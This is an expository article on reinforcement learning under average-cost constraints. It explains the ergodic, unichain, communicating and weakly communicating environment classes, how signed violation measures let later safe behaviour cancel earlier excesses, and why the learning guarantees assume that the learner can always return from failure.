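# Ergodicity and communicating assumptions in learning under average-cost constraints

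## What is an average-cost constraint, and which environments does its theory assume?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts repeatedly in an environment, earns reward, and must keep a cost within a limit. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from trial and error, use CMDPs to study safety. The reward represents the task, and the cost represents damage, delay or spent resources. In the average-cost version, the limit applies to the average cost per step over an unending run. A learner that doesn't know its environment at the start will exceed the limit at times, and most of the theorems that bound the excess assume that the learner can always get back to the states that matter. This assumption is reasonable for a radio that has transmitted too often in the last minute, but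 not for a machine that can wreck itself. It comes in several strengths, with names from the theory of Markov chains: ergodic, unichain, communicating, and weakly communicating.

### Reward, cost and the long run

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function. At each step the learner observes the state, takes an action, and receives a reward that depends on both. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so the rule doesn't change over time. It is deterministic if it assigns one action to each state, and randomised if it draws the action from fixed probabilities for that state.

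*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) distinguishes three ways of scoring a policy's rewards. In an episodic problem, the environment returns to its initial state after a number of steps, as a video game does when the player restarts it. In a discounted problem, later rewards count for less, which suits finance, where inflation reduces the value of money. In an average-reward problem, every step has the same weight and the environment never resets. The policy's score is the expected total reward over T steps divided by T, in the limit as T grows. Average cost is defined the same way, with cost in place of reward.

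The CMDP joins the two. Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, let rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, fix a threshold τ (tau), and state the problem as:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ τ.

Aggarwal and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rewards, the costs and the threshold, but not the transition probabilities. Their example is a wireless sensor whose state consists of the condition of the radio channel and the length of the queue of unsent packets. Each packet that gets through gives one unit of reward, but each transmission uses power, and the average power must stay under a cap. The sensor may therefore do best to wait for a good channel or a long queue before transmitting.

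Two running totals measure how well a learner does. Regret is the reward that the best permitted policy would have earned over T steps, minus what the learner earned. Cumulative violation is the sum of cost minus threshold. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, and g for the average reward of the best permitted policy. Then

regret = Σ (g − r_t) and cumulative violation = Σ (c_t − τ),

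where both sums run from t = 1 to T. Both use the rewards and costs of the learner's one actual run, whereas g is an expectation. If a proof shows that both totals grow more slowly than T, the shortfall and the excess per step shrink towards nothing.

The violation is signed, so steps below the threshold subtract from it. Aggarwal and colleagues replace a negative total with zero, but only after summing over all steps, so a step below the threshold still offsets one above it. For the benchmark g, Chen and colleagues assume that some stationary policy attains the optimum. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, point out that a weakly communicating CMDP may have no optimal stationary policy, and they explicitly assume that one exists.

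The occupation measure of a policy is the long-run share of time that it spends on each state-action pair. The policy's average cost is the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's cost multiplied by its share of time, and its average reward is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. A limit on average cost therefore restricts how a policy divides its time, and anything that takes up a vanishing share of an infinite run does not affect whether the policy meets the limit.

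### A robot that can break

For example, a robot can be either working (state W) or failed (state F). In W, its slow action earns 0.5 per step and has no hazard (probability of failing on a given step). Its fast action earns 1 per step and has a hazard of 0.001. In F, the robot earns nothing, and repair returns it to W with probability q per step. The robot incurs a cost of 1 per step in F and no cost in W. The threshold is 0.01, so it may spend at most 1% of its time in F.

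Suppose that the robot always goes fast. In the long run it must enter F as often as it leaves. If x is the share of time in F, then 0.001 × (1 − x) = q × x, which gives

x = 0.001 / (0.001 + q).

With q = 0.1, a repair takes ten steps on average, and x is 0.001/0.101, or about 0.0099. This is just under the threshold, so the constraint permits always going fast, which earns 0.99 per step, compared with 0.5 for always going slow. Over 10,000 steps, a robot that always went slow would have a regret of about 4,900 and a cumulative violation of −100.

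If repair is slow enough that q is below 0.099, the robot has to mix its two actions. It may go fast on about half of its working steps when q = 0.05, and on about one in a hundred when q = 0.001. The permitted share shrinks in proportion to q but stays above zero as long as q does.

At q = 0, F becomes an absorbing failure state, meaning one that no action can leave. A robot that always goes fast has a 37 percent chance of still working after 1,000 steps, and less than one chance in 20,000 after 10,000 steps. If it goes fast only one step in a hundred, at random, it lasts 100,000 steps on average before failing. Any stationary policy that ever goes fast from W is certain to fail, and since it then stays in F forever, its average cost is 1. The policy that never goes fast has an average cost of 0, so no stationary policy that starts from W has an average cost between 0 and 1.

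Lee and Ryu (2026) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* that the average reward can jump in this way as the policy changes, but only at policies that give some action zero probability, such as always going slow. A robot that counts its steps can also go fast a few times and then stop. Its average cost equals the probability that it ever fails, by an identity that Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*.

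Discounting would obscure the difference between a robot that survives and one that does not. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step counts for nine tenths of the one before. If the weights are rescaled to sum to one and the robot is never repaired, always going fast has a discounted cost of 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.0089. This policy meets a threshold of 0.01 even though the robot is certain to be wrecked eventually. Yu and colleagues note more generally that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on average cost.

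### Five kinds of environment

The cases q = 0.1 and q = 0 differ in whether any route leads from F back to W. The standard classification of MDPs sorts environments by such routes, starting from the behaviour of a single stationary policy. Under that policy, a state is recurrent if the process, once there, is certain to return, and transient if there is some chance that it never does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) also distinguishes the two by the expected number of visits to a state when the process starts there, which is infinite for a recurrent state and finite for a transient one.

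A recurrent class is a set of states that the policy never leaves once inside, and in which it keeps revisiting every state. With finitely many states, every run ends up in a recurrent class. The long-run average depends only on which class the run reaches, because the steps spent in transient states become a vanishing share of the total. For the robot with q = 0.1, always going fast makes W and F a single recurrent class. Always going slow makes W the only recurrent state, because a robot that starts out broken, in F, returns to W and stays there.

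An MDP is *ergodic* if every stationary policy visits every state again and again, without a fixed cycle. The robot as described is not ergodic, because it can avoid F by always going slow. If the slow action also had a small hazard, say 0.0001, and the repair stayed, the robot would be ergodic, because under any stationary policy it would sometimes break and then be repaired. Chen and colleagues call ergodic MDPs "self-explorative". A learner in one reaches every state even if it doesn't try to. This makes learning easier, but it is an odd model of safety, since no stationary policy can avoid failure if failure is one of the states.

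An MDP is *unichain* if every stationary deterministic policy has exactly one recurrent class, plus possibly some transient states, which the process eventually leaves for good. The robot example with q = 0.1 and a hazard-free slow action is unichain. In a unichain MDP, the average reward and average cost of a stationary policy do not depend on the starting state, so a policy that meets the constraint from one starting state meets it from all.

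An MDP is *communicating* if every state can be reached from every other state under some policy, which may differ from pair to pair. Suppose a failed robot can now either call for repair or stay failed. Each state is still reachable from the other, so the MDP is communicating. It is no longer unichain, because the policy that goes slow in W and stays put in F has two recurrent classes, one for each state. The average cost of that policy is 0 from W and 1 from F.

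Policies like this one arise in ordinary engineering models. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) treats a system of parallel components that fail and can always be repaired. It proves that the model need not be unichain by giving a policy under which the process can settle into either of two loops. In one loop the policy repairs only components of the first type, and in the other only components of the second type change state.

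An MDP is *weakly communicating* if it has a closed set of mutually reachable states, plus possibly states that every policy eventually leaves for good. For example, suppose the robot with optional repair has a third state, the crate in which it arrives. Every action in the crate leads to W, and no action in the other states leads back. The MDP is no longer communicating because the robot can't return to the crate, but it is weakly communicating because the other two states can still be reached from each other.

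In the general case, called *multichain*, different actions can lead into different regions that cannot be left. The robot with q = 0 is a two-state example. Omidi and colleagues use a three-state example. In the start state, one action is to wait, and the other may lead to a goal state or a forbidden state, neither of which can be left.

Every ergodic MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every MDP that is unichain or communicating is also weakly communicating. The general case includes all of these classes. Unichain and communicating MDPs overlap, but neither class contains the other. For example, the robot with optional repair is communicating but not unichain, and the reverse is true of a robot that arrives in a crate and always receives repair.

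*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) stresses that the size of the gaps depends on which policies the definitions cover. The ergodic and unichain conditions restrict every policy, whereas reachability in a communicating MDP needs only some policy. If two separate unichain environments with deterministic moves are joined by a door in each direction, the result is generally not unichain, because a policy may never use the doors, but it is weakly communicating.

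Conditions that must hold for every policy are also harder to check. Testing whether an MDP is communicating is quick, because it only requires checking that every state can be reached from every other. Deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) provides efficient algorithms for MDPs in which some state, such as permanent failure, is absorbing under some action.

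Dewanto and Gallagher record two senses of "multichain". In the strict sense, at least one stationary policy has two or more recurrent classes. In the loose sense, which Lee and Ryu use, the term covers any MDP. The robot with optional repair is also multichain in the strict sense, even though it can always return to work. For permanent failure, the relevant distinction is whether the MDP is weakly communicating.

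The term "ergodic" is used even less consistently. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) omits the condition about fixed cycles from its definition, so an environment whose two states alternate counts as ergodic. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) instead uses the word for a process in which the average over time along one run equals the average over many runs. This is a property of a process under one policy. For example, a robot that starts in W and always goes slow has this property because every run earns 0.5 per step, whether or not a failed robot can be repaired.

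### Where permanent failure falls

If the model has an absorbing failure state, the class of the MDP depends on whether any policy can stay out of that state forever. A robot with q = 0 and a slow-action hazard of 0.0001 lasts 10,000 steps on average if it always goes slow and 1,000 if it always goes fast. Under every policy, the robot eventually leaves W for good and F is the only recurrent class, so the MDP is weakly communicating and even unichain.

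Belonging to the class helps little in this case. Every policy has average reward 0 and average cost 1, so the criterion does not distinguish the robot that lasts ten times longer, and no policy can meet a threshold of 0.01. The theory excludes such problems through a second standard assumption, the Slater condition, which requires that some policy have an average cost strictly below the threshold. Yu and colleagues adopt this condition, as do many others.

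If the slow action is hazard-free again and q is still 0, a policy that always goes slow stays in W forever. W and F are then separate recurrent classes under that policy, so the MDP is multichain. It is also not weakly communicating, which would require a closed set of mutually reachable states, with every state outside it transient under every policy. F would have to be in that set because no policy leaves F, and W could not be in it because W can't be reached from F. W would therefore have to be transient under every policy, but it is recurrent under the policy that always goes slow.

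The same argument works for any finite number of states with one absorbing failure state. Such an MDP is weakly communicating if and only if every policy is certain to fail eventually from every starting state. Failures that the learner can repair do not by themselves violate the assumption, and neither do permanent failures that no policy could have prevented. The assumption excludes failures that are both permanent and avoidable, which seem to be the kind a safety constraint is meant to prevent.

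However, the robot could fail permanently in two ways, by burning out its motor or by falling down a shaft. If the model gives each failure its own absorbing state, the MDP is not weakly communicating, even if the robot is certain to fail in one way or the other. If the two states have the same reward and cost, merging them into one removes this problem.

An agent can also make an irreversible change without breaking down. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) describes an agent that descends a steep slope and cannot climb back, as well as a risky route that permanently damages the agent's components. Yu and Heidt write that in a weakly communicating MDP, "mistakes can always be undone". They regard any real system with effectively irrevocable decisions as a multichain problem and consider such systems pervasive.

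Learning theory for average-cost constraints almost always assumes that the environment is at least weakly communicating. Aggarwal and colleagues assume ergodicity, a stronger condition, for most of their monograph, and describe the weakly communicating class as the largest for which one can hope to prove guarantees that cover every instance. Chen and colleagues call the weakly communicating condition necessary for learning even without constraints. The bounds often involve the diameter or the bias span. The diameter is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the fastest policy for that pair. The bias span is the most that the choice of starting state can change total future reward, measured relative to the long-run average.

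The applications cited for this work do not always fit the assumption. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) motivates safe reinforcement learning with collisions in autonomous driving, robots that damage their surroundings, and patients harmed by unreliable decisions, but its theorems assume a weakly communicating environment. Some of these harms are repairable, and a long-run average may describe them well enough. But an environment is not weakly communicating if it contains a fatal collision that is permanent and that slower driving would have prevented.

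## How can later good behaviour cancel early violations?

A learner's early violations don't affect its long-run average cost, because that average gives no weight to any finite stretch of the run. Separately, later steps below the threshold can offset earlier steps above it in the cumulative violation.

### Dilution and repayment

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.01 and a learner spends its first thousand steps at cost 1. Each of these steps exceeds the threshold by 0.99, so the total excess is 990. If the learner then runs at an average cost of exactly 0.01, its average over the first T steps is 0.01 + 990/T, which is 0.02 after 99,000 steps and 0.0101 after 9.9 million. In general, a fixed excess of K adds K/T to the average, which goes to zero as T grows. The learner therefore meets the constraint in the limit, even though its cumulative violation is still 990.

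To cancel the violation, the learner needs an average cost below the threshold. At an average cost of 0.005, each step takes 0.005 off the cumulative violation, so the learner needs 198,000 steps to bring it back to zero. The total cost is then 1,990 over 199,000 steps, an average of exactly 1%. The robot whose repairs take ten steps on average (q = 0.1) can reach an average cost of 0.005 by going fast on about half of its working steps. It then earns about 0.75 per step instead of 0.99, so it loses about 48,000 units of reward while cancelling the 990 units of violation.

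For some costs, it is right to let later savings cancel early excesses. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, describe a wireless node much like the sensor of Aggarwal and colleagues. Energy that the node saves now is available later, so an hour of low use makes up for an hour of high use. Yu and colleagues mention the reverse problem, in which a transmitter minimises its power consumption subject to a limit on average delay. If users care about the mean delay, faster packets later compensate for a few slow ones at the start. In both examples the harm is proportional to total energy use or delay, so a saving offsets an equal excess.

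Discounting can hide long-term harm, as it did for the robot that is never repaired. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) prefer the average for this reason in *ACPO*, but their theory assumes an ergodic MDP, where no state can trap the learner.

### Aiming below the threshold

A learner can arrange to repay its excess before it knows how large the excess will be. It aims at a tightened threshold, τ − ε, where ε is a small slack. Suppose that errors in its estimates and bad luck can push its total cost over T steps at most B units above the tightened limit of (τ − ε)T. Then

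cumulative violation ≤ B − εT.

Setting ε = B/T makes the right-hand side zero. If B grows like √T, the slack ε shrinks like 1/√T, so the learner gives up little per step in a long run.

Chen and colleagues use this device for ergodic MDPs. They assume that some policy has an average cost of at most c⁰ from every starting state, and that the learner knows c⁰, which is below τ. They cap the slack at half the gap between τ and c⁰. With τ = 0.01 and c⁰ = 0, the cap is 0.005, so the learner needs at least 198,000 steps to offset an error of 990. In a long enough run, the slack cancels all the positive terms, and with high probability the cumulative violation is zero or less. In a shorter run, the violation can't exceed the number of steps. The two cases together give a bound that doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

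This can reduce the learner's reward. Chen and colleagues prove that a slack of ε lowers the best attainable average reward by at most ε/(τ − c⁰). In the example, offsetting one unit of excess may therefore reduce total reward by up to 100 units, and offsetting 990 may increase the regret by up to 99,000. Singh and colleagues also tighten thresholds to trade off reward and the various costs against one another, but they prove that no algorithm can make all the totals small at once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies a tightened threshold to episodic problems, where an episode below the limit can also offset one above it.

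Yu and colleagues, in their paper on state augmentation, add a running total to the state. It starts at zero, rises with each step whose cost is above the threshold and falls with each step whose cost is below it. When the total is above zero, the learner loses reward for raising it and gains reward for lowering it. When the total is below zero there is no penalty, so the learner may exceed the threshold until the total returns to zero. The paper builds on an earlier design that imposes an infinite penalty as soon as the learner exceeds its budget.

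### What a bound on the total promises

A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T. For example, suppose a theorem guarantees a cumulative violation of at most 10√T. After a million steps, the total violation is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per step on average. After 100 million steps, the total can reach 100,000, but the average is at most 0.001. The bound on the average approaches zero as T grows.

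Under the bound, the learner may spread this total over the run in any way. Ten thousand steps at cost 1 could come one at a time or in a single block, possibly at the end. Steps with costs below the threshold enlarge the allowance further. The bound accounts for harm only through the cost that the model assigns to each step. Costs lie between 0 and 1 in most of these theorems, so the worst event in the model counts as 1.

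Singh and colleagues consider a requirement that does restrict timing. They imagine a generator that supplies τ units of a resource per step, and a learner that can use only what has already arrived. The total cost can therefore never exceed τ times the number of steps so far. The learner can't exceed this limit early and compensate later, but it can save the resource and use it all at once. After 100,000 steps at zero cost with τ = 0.01, it has a surplus of 1,000 units. Together with the units that continue to arrive, this is enough for 1,010 consecutive steps at cost 1.

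To ensure that some policy can meet this requirement, Singh and colleagues assume that every state has an action that costs less than the threshold. The robot violates this assumption even when repairs are quick, because every step in the failed state F costs 1.

### Counting only the excess

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define a stricter total that excludes repayment. They study episodic problems with K episodes of fixed length, and the learner chooses one policy per episode. Write v_k for the expected total cost of the policy in episode k, and α for the limit on that cost. The two measures are

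signed violation = Σ (v_k − α) and strict violation = Σ max(0, v_k − α),

where both sums run over the K episodes. An episode below the limit adds nothing to the strict sum, so it can't repay an earlier one. If a learner alternates between policies that exceed the limit by 2 and policies that stay 2 below it, its signed violation after 100 episodes is 0 and its strict violation is 100. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall. Driving too cautiously in the next episode doesn't help.

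Some widely used algorithms do alternate like this. Lagrangian methods multiply cost by a penalty weight, which they raise after a violation and lower when the learner stays within the limit. A high weight makes the next policies overcautious, so the weight falls and the policies become unsafe again. Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. For the two that solve a linear program before each episode, they proved that the strict violation grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors. For the two Lagrangian algorithms, they could bound only the signed sum, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

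In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues obtained a strict bound of order √K with a Lagrangian method that required heavy computation. The 2024 paper then gave the first strict bound for an efficient primal-dual method, which slightly adjusts the policy and the Lagrange multiplier after every episode. The method adds terms that damp the swings, and its bound grows like K^0.93. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, K^0.93 is about 380,000, while √K is 1,000.

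In simulations on small random problems, Müller, Alatur and colleagues found that the standard primal-dual algorithm kept crossing the limit, and that larger update steps made the swings faster but no smaller. The damped version settled on a safe policy. They tuned its settings by hand because, with the values from the proof, any benefit appears only after many episodes. The standard algorithm did better on the signed measure and worse on the strict one, so it would have looked better in a comparison that used only the signed measure, despite being less safe.

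Researchers have since tightened the strict bounds for episodic problems. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) brings the strict totals for both reward and cost down to order √K. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) has a violation bound of about the same order when costs are random with a fixed distribution. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also proves a sublinear strict bound for random costs, but only a signed one when an adversary chooses them. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) reaches order √K by adding only positive estimated violations to the penalty weight, so safe episodes no longer cancel the violations accumulated there.

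*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the strictest of these results on violation. Strict violation stays nearly constant as the number of episodes K grows, while strict regret grows like K^(5/6). The method also tightens the threshold, but the argument from the last section no longer works because slack in one episode can't offset error in another. Instead, the slack has to cover the error within each episode. It shrinks over time, but no faster than the error does, so the remaining violations add up to a nearly constant total.

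There doesn't yet seem to be a comparable result for average cost. Müller, Alatur and colleagues left that setting to future work. Yu and colleagues bound the signed sum both in their paper on weakly communicating CMDPs and in their later paper on state augmentation.

Strict violation is hard to define here partly because an unending run has no episodes to compare with a limit. If every step counted separately, the robot that always goes fast with q = 0.1 would add 0.99 for each step in F, or about 0.0098 per step overall. Its strict violation would grow in proportion to T even though it meets the constraint. A usable definition would probably have to compare the threshold with the long-run average cost of the learner's current policy.

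### What the strict measure still allows

The strict measure uses each policy's expected cost, not what happens in the episode. If a policy crashes the vehicle once in a thousand episodes and its expected cost is within the limit, the episode with the crash adds nothing to the violation.

Counting actual crashes wouldn't rule them out either. Suppose each crash has a cost of 1 and a replacement vehicle continues from the next step. Ten crashes then add at most 10 to the strict sum, and their contribution to the average, at most 10/T, goes to zero as T grows. A bound that grows like √T allows more crashes as the run gets longer, and a constant bound still allows a fixed number. Raising the cost to 1,000 reduces the number of crashes a given bound allows, but any finite number of crashes still adds only a finite amount.

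Limits on single steps leave the same gap. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the threshold to each step rather than to a whole episode. Its proof bounds how many times the learner can choose an action whose cost exceeds the threshold, and uses the fact that a single step adds at most 1 to the violation. Zuo and colleagues motivate the strict measure with automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. But a nearly constant total violation still allows a few severe breaches, and in their model each episode starts afresh regardless of what happened in the last one.

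### The condition behind both effects

Later good behaviour can dilute an early violation only if the learner can still reach states from which some policy keeps the average cost at or below the threshold. To offset the violation's excess cost, that policy must keep the average cost strictly below the threshold. In episodic problems, the learner can always reach such states if a safe policy exists, because every episode begins from the same state.

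The analysis by Chen and colleagues includes the condition in c⁰, which has to hold from every starting state. If nobody can repair the robot (q = 0), every policy has an average cost of 1 from F, so the smallest possible c⁰ is 1, which is far above the threshold and leaves no slack. A robot that fails at step 1,000 then adds 0.99 to its cumulative violation on every later step, and its average cost climbs towards 1, unless the model assigns a cost only at the moment of failure.

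## Where do the learning guarantees rely on being able to return?

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to plan with estimates. To bound the damage from errors in those estimates, the proofs multiply the size of each error by the largest difference that landing in one state instead of another can make. That difference is finite if the learner can always get back. The class of environment affects how easily a proof can bound the difference, the rate of the guarantee, and what the learner needs to know in advance.

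### Diameter and bias span

The diameter, the longest expected travel time between two states under the fastest policy for that pair, is

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over policies π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

An MDP is communicating if and only if its diameter D is finite. With q = 0.1, the robot takes ten steps on average to get from F to W. Getting from W to F takes 1,000 steps on average even if the robot always goes fast, so the diameter is 1,000. The diameter includes the trip into failure even though that trip is undesirable. If repair takes more than 1,000 steps on average, D equals 1/q, and at q = 0 it is infinite.

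Now take a stationary policy with the same average reward J from every state. Its bias v(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards, minus J for each step. The biases satisfy the Bellman equation

J + v(s) = r(s) + Σ p(s′|s) v(s′),

where r(s) is the expected reward in s, p(s′|s) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The bias span is the largest v(s) minus the smallest.

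Costs also have a bias and a span. A robot that always goes slow incurs no cost if it starts in W, but if it starts in F, it incurs a cost of 1 per step until it is repaired. The span of its cost bias is therefore 1/q, which is 10 when q = 0.1 and a million when q is one in a million. At q = 0, the two starting states have different average costs, so the difference in total cost grows forever.

### How an estimation error becomes regret

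Suppose the learner has estimated probabilities p̂ and computed a policy that would earn Ĵ per step, with bias v̂, if the estimates were right. If the policy is deterministic, the Bellman equation for the estimated model gives

Ĵ − r_t = Σ (p̂ − p) v̂ + [Σ p v̂ − v̂(s_t)],

where s_t is the state at step t and both sums run over the possible next states. The bracket is the expected change in v̂ over one step. Over a long run these changes cancel, apart from the difference between the first and last states and random fluctuations of order √T times the span. The remaining term is at most half the total error in the estimated probabilities, multiplied by the span of v̂.

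The same equation holds for cost. If the learner's estimate of the hazard is wrong by 0.0001 and the span is 10, the average cost per step differs from the prediction by at most 0.001. With the same error and a span of a million, the bound is 100 per step, which is uninformative because no step costs more than 1.

The estimates improve with experience. After n tries of an action in a state, the total error in the estimated probabilities is about √(S/n), where S is the number of states. With A actions, the errors over T steps add up to at most about √S × √(SAT), which is S√(AT). Many algorithms are also optimistic, meaning that they plan with the most favourable model that the data allow. The predicted reward Ĵ is then at least as high as the benchmark g, and the regret is at most of order

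span × S√(AT).

### Constraints weaken the link between span and diameter

Without constraints, the span is at most the diameter, D. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved this in 2010 for the optimistic plans of their algorithm, UCRL2. If the expected total future reward from one state were more than D below that from another, a learner in the worse state could do better by travelling to the other, because the trip takes at most D steps on average and gives up at most one unit of reward per step.

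This argument fails under a constraint, because the quickest route may exceed the cost limit and the best permitted policy may not take it. Chen and colleagues raise this objection against two papers from 2021. One applies the argument of Jaksch and colleagues to a policy that the learner computes under a constraint. In the other, *Markov Decision Processes with Long-Term Average Constraints*, Agarwal and colleagues make the stronger claim that D bounds the bias span of every stationary policy.

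The robot is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Suppose that in F it can choose between a repair that takes ten steps on average and one that takes 10,000. It returns to W either way, so the MDP is unichain, and its diameter is still 1,000. But a policy that goes slow in W and chooses the slow repair has a cost-bias span of 10,000.

The abstract of the 2021 paper gives a bound for unichain MDPs in terms of the diameter. The group published the work in 2022 as *Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints*. That version's abstract instead assumes an ergodic MDP and uses the mixing time, which measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. This change is consistent with the objection, since in an ergodic MDP the mixing time does bound the span of every policy under the true transition probabilities.

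Under a constraint, there may also be no best stationary policy to compare the learner with. For example, suppose a machine has a busy mode and an idle mode, and its average cost must not exceed 0.5. Each busy step costs 1, and earns 1 if the machine stays busy but nothing if it switches to idle. Idle steps cost and earn nothing. The machine can switch modes in a single step, so D = 1. If it switches with probability ε per step from either mode, it is busy half the time and earns (1 − ε)/2 on average. A smaller positive ε therefore earns more, but at ε = 0 the machine never switches, so it violates the constraint if it starts busy and earns nothing if it starts idle.

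So no stationary policy attains the best value, 0.5. A policy that counts its steps can attain it by staying in each mode for longer and longer stretches. The stationary policies that come close have a cost-bias span of 1/(2ε), which has no upper limit even though D is 1.

Chen and colleagues use a textbook theorem to show that an optimal stationary policy exists. In their paper on state augmentation, Yu and colleagues assume that such a policy exists and that its average reward and average cost don't depend on the starting state.

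### Ergodic environments

In an ergodic MDP, the learner collects data about every state whatever it does. Singh and colleagues rely on this in UCB-CMDP, an extension of UCRL2. The algorithm keeps a set of models whose probabilities are close to the observed frequencies. At the start of each episode, it picks the model and policy that together give the highest reward while satisfying the constraint. It follows the policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and then a new episode begins. If no model in the set has a policy that satisfies the constraint, the algorithm uses a policy fixed in advance. The environment doesn't reset between episodes.

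Singh and colleagues call their environments unichain, but they require more than a single recurrent class. Under every policy, the expected time to get from any state to any other must be finite. The robot with q = 0.1 doesn't satisfy this condition, because it never gets from W to F if it always goes slow.

One version of their paper states bounds of order √T for both regret and violation, but later papers give the algorithm's rate as T^(2/3). Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the lack of a tight bound on the bias span in the estimated model, which may not be ergodic even when the true environment is.

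Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by improving the current policy in small steps, instead of planning a new one from the estimated model. Their analysis uses two time scales. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which, under any policy and from any start, the probabilities of being in each state differ from their long-run values by at most 1/4 in total. The hitting time is

t_hit = max over policies π and states s of 1/μ_π(s),

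where μ_π(s) is the long-run share of time that policy π spends in s.

Suppose the robot's slow action has a hazard of 0.0001 and q = 0.1, which makes the robot ergodic. If it always goes slow, it spends one step in 1,001 in F, so t_hit is 1,001. The mixing time is 20.

The algorithm divides the run into episodes of about 16 t_mix t_hit (log₂ T)² steps and follows one policy in each. It adjusts the reward by subtracting a penalty for cost. To estimate the value of a state, it records the total adjusted reward over the N steps after a visit, where N = 4 t_mix log₂ T. It averages these records, leaving a gap of at least N steps between them so that they are nearly independent. The value of an action is the immediate adjusted reward plus the estimated value of the next state, averaged over the estimated transition probabilities. The algorithm then shifts probability towards actions with high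 values and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

The episode length includes t_hit because the run has to come back to each state often enough to produce these records.

After episode k, the algorithm also updates the dual variable λ_k, which sets the size of the penalty:

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + (average cost in episode k) + ε − τ,

where ε is the slack that tightens the threshold. The algorithm keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. It leaves the first N steps of the episode out of the average, so that the state in which the previous episode ended hardly affects the result.

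Neither part of the method works if a failure state is absorbing. After a failure, the run never leaves that state, so μ_π(s) is zero for every other state, t_hit is infinite, and the run adds no more records for those states. Leaving out the first N steps doesn't help, because the failure affects every later step equally.

The regret of this algorithm grows like √T, but the constant that bounds its constraint violation can be huge. For the robot with t_hit = 1,001 and t_mix = 20, this constant is about 8 × 10^19, ignoring logarithms and numerical factors. In any run with fewer steps than that, the bound adds no information. The episodes are also long. In a run of a billion steps, each would take about 290 million, so only three would fit. An implementation could use shorter episodes, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

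### Unichain environments

Many systems are not ergodic because they have a start-up phase that they never repeat. Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization*, assume only that each policy has a single recurrent class. They also allow policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, instead of a table with an entry for every state.

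Data from transient states would bias the estimates of long-run averages, so the learner begins each update with a burn-in, running its current policy for B steps without using the data. Let C_hit be the longest expected time to enter the recurrent class, over all policies and starting states. The probability that the burn-in is too short falls like 2^(−B/(2C_hit)), so B only has to be a large enough multiple of log T. Earlier work on problems without constraints used burn-ins of order √T. With about T/log T updates, burn-ins of that length would take longer than the whole run.

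After the burn-in, the learner estimates averages and gradients from stretches of random length, most of them short and a few long. Multi-level Monte Carlo combines these stretches so that the bias is as small as if every stretch were long.

Regret and violation then grow like √T, apart from errors that arise because the parameterised policies and value estimates can't represent every case exactly. In their paper on state augmentation, Yu and colleagues note that these errors can add terms proportional to T, and that the violation bound applies to the average costs of the successive policies, not to the costs the learner incurs during its run.

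The proof relies on the process being able to return when the policy changes. The process enters the new policy's recurrent class from any state the old policy leaves it in, and the long-run average depends only on that class. If both of the robot's actions had a hazard and q were 0, the burn-in would last until the robot broke, but the Slater condition rules this case out.

### Communicating environments

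In a communicating MDP, a learner following its current policy may stay in one part of the environment, so it has to travel to neglected states deliberately. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) presents a posterior sampling algorithm that does this.

The learner starts with a prior distribution over transition probabilities and updates it with Bayes' rule as data arrive. At the start of each episode, it draws one model from the current distribution. If some policy satisfies the constraint in that model, the learner computes and follows the best such policy. Otherwise, it picks the state it has visited least and follows the shortest route there in the drawn model. It finds this route by assigning a cost of 1 to every step spent in any other state and minimising the average cost.

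Once the learner has tried every action in every state about √(T/A) times, the constraint can very probably be met in the drawn models. The separate exploration then ends, after on the order of √T steps.

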